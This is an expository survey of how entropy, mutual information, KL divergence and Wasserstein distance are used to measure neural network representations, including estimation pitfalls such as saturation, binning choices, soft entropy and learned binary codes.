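# Information-theoretic and optimal-transport measures of neural network representations

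## Representation vectors and the distributions built from them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many arithmetic steps, using numbers (weights) adjusted during training. Along the way it produces intermediate lists of numbers, called representations of the input. A large network produces too many of these to read one by one, so researchers summarize them by measuring how varied the lists are, how much information they contain about the input, and how far one collection of lists is from another. Some of these measures come from information theory, namely entropy, mutual information and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Another, the Wasserstein distance, comes from optimal transport, a field that goes back to a problem Gaspard Monge posed in 1781 about moving earth with the least effort.

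All of these measures apply to probability distributions, so researchers must first build a distribution from a network's representation vectors. How they build it determines what the result measures. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider information theory highly useful for quantifying how a model encodes information, but they note that it does not directly establish causal mechanisms.

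### Units, layers and task representations

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. With this function and weights 2 and −1, a unit outputs 1.5 when it receives 1 and 0.5, and 0 when it receives 0 and 0.5. This output is the unit's activation. A layer is a group of units that operate in parallel, and their activations, written in a fixed order, form the layer's representation vector. Twenty-four units give a vector of 24 numbers, which is a point in a 24-dimensional space. The vectors that one layer produces over a set of inputs make up an activation sample.

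Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate vector for every token at every layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 100 representation vectors per layer. Each layer adds to each token's vector the output of an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and the output of a small network that transforms each position on its own. Barez and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream.

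Some networks also receive an instruction about what to do with the input. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network that takes an animal and a class of features. Given "elephant" and the class "category", it should mark only the elephant's features in that class, such as "is an animal". The feature class, one of 36, passes through its own layer of 24 units, each with an activation between 0 and 1, before the network combines it with the information about the animal. The vector of activations in this layer is the task representation. It does not depend on the animal, so the network has one such vector per feature class.

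### Four ways to get a distribution

A probability distribution gives every possible outcome a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. A task vector such as (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) is not a distribution because its entries sum to 1.8. Dividing each entry by 1.8 gives roughly (0.50, 0.44, 0.06), which sums to one, but these numbers are not the probabilities of anything because the network does not pick units at random. An ordinary trained network also produces the same vector each time it receives the same input, so the randomness has to come from something the researcher varies or samples.

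The most direct option is to vary the input. Draw an input X at random, and the layer's vector T becomes a random variable too. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, work with layers whose units output only 0 or 1. A layer of d such units has 2^d possible patterns, and its distribution is a list of how often each pattern occurs. Here is an invented example with four equally likely inputs and two units:

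| Input | Class | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | mammal | 1 | 0 |
| dog | mammal | 1 | 1 |
| sparrow | bird | 0 | 0 |
| eagle | bird | 0 | 0 |

Patterns 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4, and 01 never occurs. Pattern 00 has probability 1/2 because the sparrow and the eagle both produce it, and each has weight 1/4. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls this operation a push-forward, which moves every point of the input distribution to a new place and carries its weight along. If the activations are real numbers, one can keep the vectors themselves as a cloud of N points with weight 1/N each. A distribution of this kind can be used to measure how much information about the input's identity or class survives in the layer, and whether the points for one class lie apart from those for another. The results depend on both the network and the collection of inputs. If the inputs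 were only sparrows and eagles, the whole distribution would be concentrated on 00, even though the network's weights were the same.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) examine how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. They stack N vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and compute K = ZZᵀ, which holds the inner product of every pair of vectors. Each eigenvalue of K is the set's squared length along one of its principal directions, and the eigenvalues add up to the total squared length, the trace of K. Dividing each eigenvalue by the trace gives weights that sum to one. Two identical vectors of length 1 give the weights (1, 0), and two perpendicular ones give (1/2, 1/2). The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) fall in between, with weights (0.8, 0.2).

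The weights here can be treated as probabilities of drawing each direction, equal to that direction's share of the total squared length, although no direction is actually drawn. Their entropy, called matrix-based entropy, measures whether the vectors are concentrated along a few directions or spread across many. The weights don't show which input lies where, and rotating the whole set leaves them unchanged. Skean and colleagues use as rows either the tokens of a single prompt or one averaged vector for each of many prompts, so the entropy measures spread within a prompt in the first case and across prompts in the second.

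The columns of the table above give each unit's response to each animal in turn, (1, 1, 0, 0) for unit A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for unit B. Neuroscientists call such a response profile a tuning curve. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) treat each neuron's profile over M stimuli as a point in an M-dimensional space and give each of the N neurons equal weight, 1/N. The random variable is now the response profile of a neuron picked at random. This distribution is suited to testing whether two networks contain similar neurons. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, and the networks may differ in size because the dimensions of the space are stimuli, but both networks must have received the same stimuli. Rotating the activation space, which left the eigenvalues unchanged, mixes A and B into units with new profiles and so moves the points. Khosla and Williams wanted this sensitivity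 to rotation, which most popular measures for comparing networks lack.

Nam and colleagues hold the task fixed and vary the network, which the constructions so far leave unchanged. They vary it with an ablation mask, a string with a 0 for each unit to set to zero and a 1 for each unit to leave alone. The mask is the random variable, and masks under which the network does the task better get higher probability. This distribution is called the ablation mask distribution (AMD). Suppose a task layer has two units, and the network does well as long as the first one stays on. The masks 11 and 10 might then get probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 00 only 0.05 each. The first unit is on in 90% of draws and the second in 50%, as expected for a unit that doesn't affect performance.

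An AMD identifies which units the network needs for a task. It is the only one of these constructions that can start from a single task vector, and the only one that includes an intervention. Its probabilities therefore carry causal information, but this information is about the effect of setting units to zero and may not hold for other interventions.

### Entropy

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution. For a random variable T with probabilities p(t),

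$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t),$$

and with a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin 1 bit, and k equally likely outcomes have log₂ k bits. The layer in the table, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, has

$$H(T) = \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 1.5 \text{ bits}.$$

One can read this as the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the pattern. The first question is whether the pattern is 00. Half the time the answer is yes, and half the time a second question is needed to distinguish 10 from 11, so the average is 1.5.

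Those 1.5 bits are the joint entropy of the two units, H(A, B), which comes from applying the formula to pairs of values. Unit A is on half the time, so its own entropy is 1 bit. Unit B is on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. These sum to 1.81 bits, more than the joint entropy, because the units are not independent. Unit B is never on when A is off. Joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, and it equals that sum only when the units are independent.

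Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known, averaged over the values of the known one:

$$H(B\mid A) = \sum_a p(a)\,H(B\mid A=a) = H(A,B) - H(A).$$

When A is off, B is always off, so the uncertainty is 0 bits. When A is on, B is equally likely to be on or off, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, which matches 1.5 − 1.

The meaning of entropy depends on how the distribution was built. High entropy over inputs indicates a layer that keeps many inputs apart, while high entropy over masks, as Nam and colleagues explain, indicates a task that depends on few of the units. The two-unit AMD above has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, nearly the same as the 1.5 bits of the layer in the table, but 1 bit of it comes from the second unit, whose ablation makes no difference.

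### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X\mid T) = H(T) - H(T\mid X).$$

Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For units A and B it is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, which equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy.

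The four animals in the table are equally likely, so the input X has an entropy of 2 bits. Patterns 10 and 11 each identify the animal completely. Pattern 00 occurs half the time and leaves two candidates, so the layer loses H(X | T) = 0.5 bits of information about the animal, and I(X;T) = 1.5 bits. I(X;T) equals H(T) because the input determines the layer's pattern, which makes H(T | X) zero. The same holds for any deterministic layer with discrete activations, and Nothnagel and Geiger use this reasoning throughout. The target Y, mammal or bird, has an entropy of 1 bit, and unit A alone determines it, so I(T;Y) = 1 bit and the layer loses no information about the class.

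Could a later layer win that half bit back? The data processing inequality rules it out. If a variable S depends on X only through T, then

$$I(X;S) \le I(X;T).$$

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) apply this to a whole network by treating its layers as a Markov chain, in which each layer depends only on the one before. Information about the input and the target can then only decrease or stay the same from layer to layer. If the example had a second layer with a single unit that copied unit A, that layer would retain 1 bit about the animal and the full bit about the class. If the unit copied unit B instead, the layer would retain 0.81 bits about the animal but only 0.31 about the class, and no later layer could recover the lost information. Nothnagel and Geiger note that the two layers have equal entropy only if the map between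 them is one-to-one, for instance when the later layer only reorders the earlier layer's bits.

In a transformer, the condition "only through T" can fail when T is the vector of a single token. That vector can gain information from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions. The inequality still holds for the vectors of all positions taken together. It also implies that the raw pixels of an image carry at least as much information about its label as any layer computed from them. Mutual information does not measure whether a layer makes that information easier to read off.

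### KL divergence

Entropy describes one distribution and mutual information describes two variables with a joint distribution. Comparing two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes takes another kind of measure. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of their ratio, with weights from P:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere. For P = (1/2, 1/2) and Q = (3/4, 1/4) it is 0.21 bits, but with P and Q swapped it is 0.19 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Nam and colleagues average the two directions to get a symmetric measure, which is 0.20 bits here.

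Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of two variables from the distribution they would have if they were independent. If units A and B were independent, the patterns 10 and 00 would each have probability 3/8, and 11 and 01 would each have probability 1/8. The divergence of the actual pattern frequencies from these probabilities is again 0.31 bits.

The KL divergence of P from Q is infinite when P gives weight to an outcome to which Q gives none, because the ratio in the formula then has a zero in its denominator. Suppose P puts weight 1/3 on each of the points 0, 1 and 2, and Q puts weight 1/3 on each of 1, 2 and 3. Their supports (the sets of points with positive weight) share two points out of three, but the divergence is infinite because P has weight at 0 and Q does not. The divergence of Q from P is also infinite, because of the point 3. Both would still be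 infinite if Q's points were 101, 102 and 103.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport treats the same two distributions as piles of earth and asks how much work it takes to turn one into the other. A coupling is a plan for the move. For P with weights aᵢ at points xᵢ and Q with weights bⱼ at points yⱼ, it is a table of non-negative numbers πᵢⱼ, each the amount of mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. Row i must sum to aᵢ, so that all the mass leaves, and column j must sum to bⱼ, so that the right amount arrives. Mass from one point may split among several destinations, a freedom that Leonid Kantorovich introduced in 1942. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, given a distance d between points:

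$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1, the cost is mass times distance. One plan for {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} shifts every point one step to the right, at a cost of 3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 and 2 in place and moves the third at 0 to 3, at a cost of 1/3 × 3 = 1. A plan that spreads each point evenly over all three destinations costs 11/9, about 1.22. No plan can cost less than 1, because the average position has to move from 1 to 2. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1, whereas the KL divergence was infinite. With p = 2, which penalises long moves more heavily, the distance is still 1, but only the one-step shift achieves it; the second plan gives √3, about 1.73. If Q moves to 101, 102 and 103, the distance rises to 101.

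*Computational Optimal Transport* proves that when two distributions have the same number of equally weighted points, at least one optimal transport plan is a one-to-one matching, so the optimum is the same even if no point's mass may be split. It also proves that the p-Wasserstein distance is a true distance for p ≥ 1, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third distribution.

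*When Optimal Transport Meets Information Geometry* (2022) describes KL divergence as measuring vertical displacement and optimal transport as measuring horizontal displacement. KL compares the heights of two distributions at the same place, while transport measures how far apart their mass lies. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) gives the extreme case of two distributions concentrated at single points x and y, where the Wasserstein distance is |x − y| but the KL divergence is infinite unless x = y. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) shows the same contrast with uniform distributions on two parallel lines. As one line approaches the other, the Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero, while the KL divergence stays infinite until the lines coincide.

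Using a Wasserstein distance requires choosing d. Relabeling the outcomes doesn't change entropy, mutual information or KL divergence, so for discrete patterns these measures don't depend on whether two patterns differ in one unit or in twenty. A Wasserstein distance depends heavily on such differences, as measured by d. For clouds of activation vectors, d is often the Euclidean distance, in which case doubling every activation doubles the Wasserstein distance. Khosla and Williams use the Euclidean distance between response profiles, with p = 2. For ablation masks, Nam and colleagues count the positions in which two masks differ, so d is 1 between 110 and 111 and 3 between 110 and 001. This count weights every position equally, including those of units whose ablation has no effect on the task.

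## Estimating a layer's entropy by counting activation patterns

The table of four animals came with the probability of every pattern in the layer. For a trained network on real data nobody knows these probabilities, so researchers estimate the entropy from a sample. They run N inputs through the network, turn each representation vector into a discrete symbol and count how often each symbol occurs. In a layer of binary units, the vector of zeros and ones already is a symbol. A symbol t that occurs n_t times gets the estimated probability n_t/N, and the plug-in estimate is the entropy of these frequencies:

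$$\hat H(T) = -\sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,\log_2\frac{n_t}{N}.$$

### Why the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N

Small samples make the plug-in estimate of entropy too low on average. If a fair coin is tossed twice, the tosses match half the time, and the estimate is 0 bits. When they differ, the estimate is 1 bit, the correct value, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. The bias approaches zero as the number of samples N grows, provided the number of possible patterns stays fixed. In a network, the number of possible patterns is usually enormous, because each extra binary unit doubles it.

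With N inputs, the estimate also cannot exceed log₂ N bits. Every pattern in the sample occurs at least once, so its estimated probability n_t/N is at least 1/N, and −log₂(n_t/N) is at most log₂ N. The estimate is a weighted average of these values, so it has the same upper limit. It saturates at this limit when every input produces a different pattern. With 1,000 inputs, a saturated estimate is 9.97 bits whether the layer has 20 units or 20,000.

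Nothnagel and Geiger tested the estimator on synthetic data whose entropy they could calculate. They drew 1,000 vectors of D independent bits, with D from 1 to 20, and averaged over 20 repetitions. Each bit was 1 with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the experiment. The true entropy is D times the entropy of one bit, so it grows linearly with D. The estimates followed the true entropy for small D, fell below it from about D = 7 or 8, and flattened out towards log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits.

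With D = 10 fair bits there are 1,024 possible patterns, but 1,000 draws hit only about 640 of them, so the estimate is near 9.2 bits instead of 10. With D = 20, two draws rarely coincide, so the estimate is about 9.97 bits, close to its ceiling of log2(1,000), when the true entropy is 20. Estimates can also be too low when the true entropy is well below this ceiling. Twenty bits with probability 0.9 have a true entropy of only 9.4 bits, yet Nothnagel and Geiger found that the estimates for such bits became too low from D = 7.

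The number of samples, N, limits how wide a layer one can measure. Nothnagel and Geiger use a statistical result that, for k possible patterns, the plug-in estimator becomes suboptimal when N grows more slowly than k²/log²k. They conclude that about 800 samples are enough for seven binary neurons (2⁷ patterns) and 10,000 for ten (2¹⁰ patterns). The rule describes growth rates and leaves out a constant, so these numbers aren't sharp thresholds, but the errors at these sample sizes are small. By a standard first-order approximation, the estimator underestimates the entropy by about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, which is 0.11 bits for seven neurons with 800 samples and 0.07 bits for ten neurons with 10,000.

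Most networks in the literature are far wider. Nothnagel and Geiger cite a 2020 analysis by Raj, Nayak and Kalyani of a binary network with layers of 20 units. Each layer has about a million possible patterns, too many for the 60,000 images available. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) studied networks whose activations take one of 256 values each. Eight such units allow about 10¹⁹ patterns, which, under the rule, would require about 10³⁵ samples. A trained layer may use only a few of its possible patterns, in which case a smaller sample would be enough, but nobody knows in advance how many it uses. Nothnagel and Geiger add that the published estimates were close to log N in early epochs, as expected under saturation. In their own 375 trained binary networks, they measured only the narrowest layers, most of them ten units wide.

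### Fixed bins

Real-valued activations almost never repeat exactly, so the estimate would saturate immediately if the vectors themselves were the symbols. The analyst therefore needs coarser symbols, and usually makes them by dividing each neuron's range into K equal bins, replacing each activation with its bin number, and using the whole string of bin numbers as the symbol.

Binning discards all differences within a bin, and the analyst chooses K and the range. If there are too few bins, vectors that the network processes differently get the same symbol. The estimate saturates again if there are too many, because a layer of d neurons has K^d possible symbols, or 2.1 million for seven neurons with eight bins each. To check the choice, one can repeat the calculation with different values of K. If the estimate keeps climbing towards log₂ N as the bins get finer, it depends mainly on the bin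 width.

The range the bins cover can also distort the estimate. In binary networks, Nothnagel and Geiger found the highest entropy at the first epoch in the runs they examined closely, whereas binned estimates for real-valued networks start low and then rise. They suggest that the real-valued estimates start low because small initial weights produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins. If they are right, part of the rise during training reflects only the growth of the activations.

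Memory is another obstacle for large language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning is Forgetting* that sorting each neuron's activation into 50 bins takes about 50 times the memory of the original vectors. They consider the method intractable at the size of one model they study, which has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per vector.

### On/off patterns in ReLU networks

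A ReLU network's activations can be converted to discrete symbols without choosing a bin width, because each unit either passes its sum on unchanged or, if the sum is negative, outputs zero. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) records a 1 for each unit with a positive sum and a 0 for every other unit, in the layer under study and in all earlier layers. For all inputs that produce the same string of 1s and 0s, the network up to that layer applies the same matrix multiplication and adds the same constant. These inputs form a region of the input space, which the string identifies. The string does not record where an input lies within its region.

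The study uses these strings to measure information about the label Y. If Π is the region and T the layer's vector, their joint information about the label can be added up in two orders: I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T | Π), or I(Y;T) + I(Y;Π | T), where the bar means that the variable after it is already known. The two sums are equal, and rearranging gives

$$I(Y;T) = \text{routing information} + \text{within-region information} - \text{routing loss}.$$

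Routing information, I(Y;Π), is the information the region alone gives about the label. Within-region information, I(Y;T | Π), is the further information that the position within the region gives. Routing loss, I(Y;Π | T), is the information about the label that is lost when inputs from different regions map to the same vector.

Routing information, the information that the activation region gives about the label Y, can be higher or lower than I(Y;T). Suppose a network has a single input x, distributed symmetrically around zero. Its first layer has one unit that is active for positive x and one that is active for negative x, and its second layer adds their outputs, so that T = |x|. Positive and negative inputs lie in different regions, but x and −x give the same T. If the label is the sign of x, the region gives 1 bit, the position within it adds nothing, and the whole bit is lost in T, so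 I(Y;T) = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the label is whether |x| is above its median, the region gives nothing, the position gives 1 bit, and none of it is lost, so I(Y;T) = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Routing information is the only one of the three terms that counting can estimate directly.

The study compared the routing estimate with three established estimators on 75 small networks. The networks classified synthetic points in the plane (seven classes), breast tumours (two classes) or MNIST images of handwritten digits, each reduced to ten numbers (ten classes). Across all networks, the routing estimate correlated at 0.91 with binning, 0.92 with a clustering method and 0.89 with a nearest-neighbour method. The study acknowledges that agreement between estimators on the same finite sample cannot rule out a shared bias.

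On the digits, the nearest-neighbour estimate of I(Y;T) stayed at 2.7 to 2.8 bits through all three layers, while routing information rose from about 0.95 to 2.0 bits. The study interprets the gap as information within regions, with the caveat that the nearest-neighbour method tends to overestimate. Routing information can't fall with depth in any network, because each layer's string contains the previous layer's string, so the rise is not evidence of learning.

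In the same experiments, the choice of bin count could reverse the conclusion about which networks carry more information. On the digits, the plug-in binning estimate correlated positively with routing information at every bin count. After a standard bias correction, however, the correlation was 0.69 with eight bins per neuron, −0.57 with sixteen and −0.89 with thirty.

### Detecting saturation and trying to correct it

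Saturation makes estimates of entropy too low and estimates of information about the label too high. When nearly every region contains a single input, the region determines the label for nearly all inputs in the sample, whatever the network has learned. The estimate of H(Y | Π) therefore drops to nearly zero, and the estimate of I(Y;Π) rises to nearly H(Y), its maximum.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* proposes two checks computed directly from the counts. Occupancy is the number of distinct regions in the sample divided by N, and the singleton fraction is the share of those regions that hold only one input. For 10,000 digit images and three hidden layers, occupancy at the last layer was 0.12 with 7 units per layer, 0.74 with 15, 0.95 with 25 and 0.998 with 50. On the tumours, with 114 samples, a network with three layers of 25 units had an occupancy of 0.90, and 93%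 of its regions were singletons. Its routing estimate was 0.949 bits, exactly the entropy of the label.

Occupancy is less strict than Nothnagel and Geiger's guide because it counts only the patterns that occur, not all possible ones. Three layers of 7 units have about 2 million possible patterns, far too many for 10,000 images under the guide, but only about 1,220 occurred. A count table is therefore much more usable than the width alone suggests. However, to use occupancy, the analyst has to run the network before knowing whether the sample is large enough.

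The study tested whether four bias corrections could fix a saturated estimate, and averaged the results over combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. The last column is the average entropy of the label, which no correct value can exceed. All values are in bits.

| Occupancy | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Grassberger | Chao–Shen | Chao–Wang–Jost | H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.14 |
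| above 0.3 | 2.59 | −1.15 | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.73 |
| above 0.9 | 2.94 | −2.46 | 2.94 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.95 |

The corrections make little difference at low occupancy. At high occupancy, Miller–Madow gives negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. It subtracts (R − 1)(C − 1)/(2N ln 2) for R regions, C classes and N images. With 9,997 regions, 10 classes and 10,000 images, it subtracts about 6.5 bits, nearly twice the label's entropy of 3.32 bits. The other three corrections fail less visibly. They separately correct the entropy of the region and the joint entropy of region and label. In a saturated sample these two corrections are almost equal and cancel, so the estimate stays at its maximum.

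Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the problem either. The spread over five training runs was 0.148 bits at low occupancy and 0.002 bits at occupancy above 0.9, where the estimates are least informative.

Corrections do no better on saturated entropy estimates than they did in those tests of information about the label. Miller–Madow adds (R − 1)/(2N ln 2) to the entropy estimate, which is at most about 0.72 bits because R cannot exceed N. For 1,000 samples of 20 fair bits, it would raise the estimate from 9.97 to about 10.7 bits. More generally, a thousand samples of 40 fair bits and a thousand samples of 400 fair bits will almost certainly give the same table of counts, with a thousand patterns that occur once each, so any correction that uses only the counts must return the same number for both. Nothnagel and Geiger expect better estimators to extend the method to slightly wider layers,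 but not to networks of current size.

### Merging regions

Since the counts can't be repaired, the remaining options are to use more samples or coarser symbols. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* makes the symbols coarser by merging regions in which the network applies nearly the same matrix. Two regions may merge only if the same units are active in the layer under study and the size of the difference between their matrices, divided by the average size of the two, is at most a tolerance ε. Merging discards the identity of the original regions and ignores the constant that the network adds in each one. It can only lower the true routing information, so any error it introduces is an underestimate.

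The analyst chooses ε. At ε = 0 no regions merge, and at 1 or above most do. The study recommends 0.2 to 0.5. On digit images reduced to at least ten numbers, with ε = 0.5, merging put the estimates for networks with 15 units per layer 0.27 to 0.43 bits below the ceiling. With 25 units the drop was at most 0.07 bits, and with 50 it was at most 0.004, because almost every region had its own distinct matrix. Changing ε from 0.3 to 0.5, both within the recommended range, moved the estimate by up to 0.30 bits, so an estimate is hard to interpret without its ε. An estimate below the ceiling can also still be wrong, and the experiment had no known true value to compare it with.

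In a more revealing control, the study trained networks on the synthetic points with randomly shuffled training labels, then measured their routing information about the true labels. Shuffling reduced this information from 1.95 to 1.41 bits in a narrow network with three layers of 5 units, and from 1.83 to 1.10 bits after merging. In a network with three layers of 25 units, it fell only from 2.54 to 2.43 bits, and merging made little difference. Yet the wider network trained on shuffled labels classified only 15.9% of the test points correctly, and its occupancy was about 0.25, well short of saturation. The points of each class lie close together, so almost any fine division of the plane separates the classes to some extent. High routing information can therefore come from the data and the fineness of the partition, and low occupancy alone doesn't rule this out.

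### Soft assignment to random directions

All the symbols so far are hard, in that a vector gets one symbol or another. In his doctoral thesis, Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, introduced a soft version that is cheap enough for large language models, which he calls soft entropy. Conklin and colleagues later used it to follow such models through training. The calculation for one layer goes as follows:

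1. Scale every representation vector to length 1, so that it becomes a point on a sphere.
2. Draw n random points on the same sphere. The thesis mostly uses 50 and the later paper 100.
3. For each vector, compute the cosine of its angle to each of the n points.
4. Divide the cosines by a temperature ε, exponentiate them and divide by their sum. Each vector now has n weights that sum to one, with the largest weights on the nearest points.
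5. Average these weights over all vectors and compute the entropy of the average. Dividing by log n gives a value between 0 and 1.

The temperature controls how widely each vector's weight is spread across the reference points. Suppose there are two reference points and a vector has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with them. The weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.1, while at 0.01 almost all the weight goes to the nearer point. If every input produced this same vector, the layer's true entropy would be zero, but soft entropy at a temperature of 0.1 would be 0.53 bits. Because the method itself adds to the entropy in this way, values should be compared only when they were computed with the same settings.

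A fixed temperature also favours some models over others. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosines crowd around zero and the weights become almost equal. Wide models would then appear to spread their vectors more evenly than narrow ones for purely geometric reasons. In the thesis, Conklin multiplied all cosines by 100, equivalent to a temperature of 0.01. Conklin and colleagues instead calibrate the temperature to the number of dimensions d. They blur a single direction into a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere and choose the temperature at which its KL divergence from the uniform distribution equals log n, the largest divergence that n reference points can register. For large d this gives approximately

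$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\ln n}},$$

or about 0.0046 for 5,120 dimensions and 100 points.

Soft entropy discards the length of every vector, so doubling all activations doesn't change the estimate. It also discards most of the detail in direction, since 100 reference points can give at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. This maximum depends on the number of reference points, n, and no longer on the sample size. The method also avoids the edge effects of bins, because two nearly identical vectors always get nearly identical weights. Too high a temperature gives an entropy close to the maximum in every layer, while too low a temperature brings back hard assignment to the nearest point. Changing n is another simple test. When Conklin and colleagues halved it to 50, the mutual information values for a 7-billion-parameter model shifted somewhat, but their curve over training kept its shape.

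Sample size still matters when we condition on a label. If a four-token sequence occurs only once in the text, its conditional entropy is only the blur of one vector, and the estimate of mutual information is too high. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for sequences of one to three tokens began to converge by 5,000 samples, but estimates for four-token sequences remained noisy.

To test whether soft entropy tracks entropy in the usual sense, Conklin drew samples from 1,000 random Gaussian distributions at each of several dimensions from 16 to 256. The continuous-variable entropy of a Gaussian has an exact formula, and he converted his estimates to the same scale. Soft entropy had smaller errors than per-neuron binning, which was consistently too low, and it needed fewer samples than either binning or clustering. Clustering was slightly more accurate in the higher dimensions but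 took much more computation. Conklin notes that the conversion may add errors and that mixtures of Gaussians would be closer to what a model's layers contain. His tests also stopped at 256 dimensions, a twentieth of the 5,120 in the large model above.

### Learned binary codes

A network can also learn the symbols. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, train a small network to compress vectors from a language model into strings of bits and rebuild the vectors from those bits. The network multiplies a vector of d numbers by a matrix to get 4d numbers, replaces each negative number with 0 and the rest with 1, and multiplies the resulting bits by a second matrix. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the entropy of individual bits and the covariance between pairs of bits. The jump from 0 to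 1 has no usable slope for training, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve.

To estimate entropy, they encode a set of vectors as bit strings, find how often each bit is on, and add up the entropies of the separate bits. A plug-in estimate over whole strings can't exceed log₂ N bits for N samples, which is 18 bits for the 262,144 texts in their experiments. The sum over bits doesn't have this limit and can reach one bit for each position in the code.

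The sum of the bits' entropies is only an upper bound on the joint entropy of the code, and the two are equal only if the bits are independent. The covariance penalty doesn't guarantee independence. For example, if two bits are fair and independent, and a third is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise, every pair is uncorrelated, but the sum is 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2.

Cho and colleagues tested the estimate on synthetic vectors, each the sum of a random selection from r fixed perpendicular directions, which gives an entropy of r bits. The estimates matched r for codes of different lengths, but were clearly too high without the two penalties. The synthetic vectors suited the method because they were built from on/off directions, and vectors from a language model may not have that form. The published formula includes −p log₂ p for a bit that is on with probability p, but omits the matching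 term for the bit being off. A fair bit would then count as half a bit, which doesn't fit the reported match unless the code uses two bits per direction.

This method discards whatever the autoencoder cannot reconstruct from its code. The analyst chooses the code's length and the penalty weights. A code that is too short or too heavily penalised causes a large reconstruction error, while too weak a penalty inflates the entropy estimate. An entropy value from an autoencoder should therefore be reported with its reconstruction error.

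Cho and colleagues used this method to examine Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They took vectors at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token of each text and trained a separate autoencoder for every layer and position. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off later, which fits with attention adding context at each layer. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. The entropy curve is evidence for a limit on how varied the vectors become, but it doesn't show which earlier tokens a vector still has information about.

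They then gave the model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, preceded by varying numbers of solved examples. With more examples, entropy fell at the last token, where the model produces its answer, even though accuracy improved. Cho and colleagues conclude that the examples help by removing information that is useless for the task. The fall in entropy shows that the vectors became less varied across prompts. But they infer from the better accuracy that the lost variety was useless, and testing this would require measuring separately what the vectors encode about a review's sentiment and about everything else in it.

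## Entropy of the eigenvalues of a set of hidden states

Matrix-based entropy is computed from the inner products between representation vectors, without first converting the vectors into symbols, soft assignments or codes as the methods in the previous section do. Researchers often use it to describe the layers of large language models, where the vectors are usually called hidden states.

### The calculation

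As in the first section, the rows of Z are N vectors of D numbers each, and the weights p₁, p₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K = ZZᵀ divided by their sum. Skean and colleagues take the Rényi entropy of these weights,

$$S_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

where the analyst chooses the order α. As α approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy of the weights, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which most of the work below uses. The logarithm is natural, so the unit in this section is the nat (1.44 bits) unless another is stated.

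The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the first section had weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their entropy is 0.50 nats at α = 1 and 0.39 at α = 2, because a higher order gives large eigenvalues more influence. Skean and colleagues state the opposite in their appendix. The entropy at α = 2 can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because the sum of the squared weights equals the sum of the squared entries of K divided by the square of its trace. Here that is 2.72/4 = 0.68, and −log 0.68 is 0.39.

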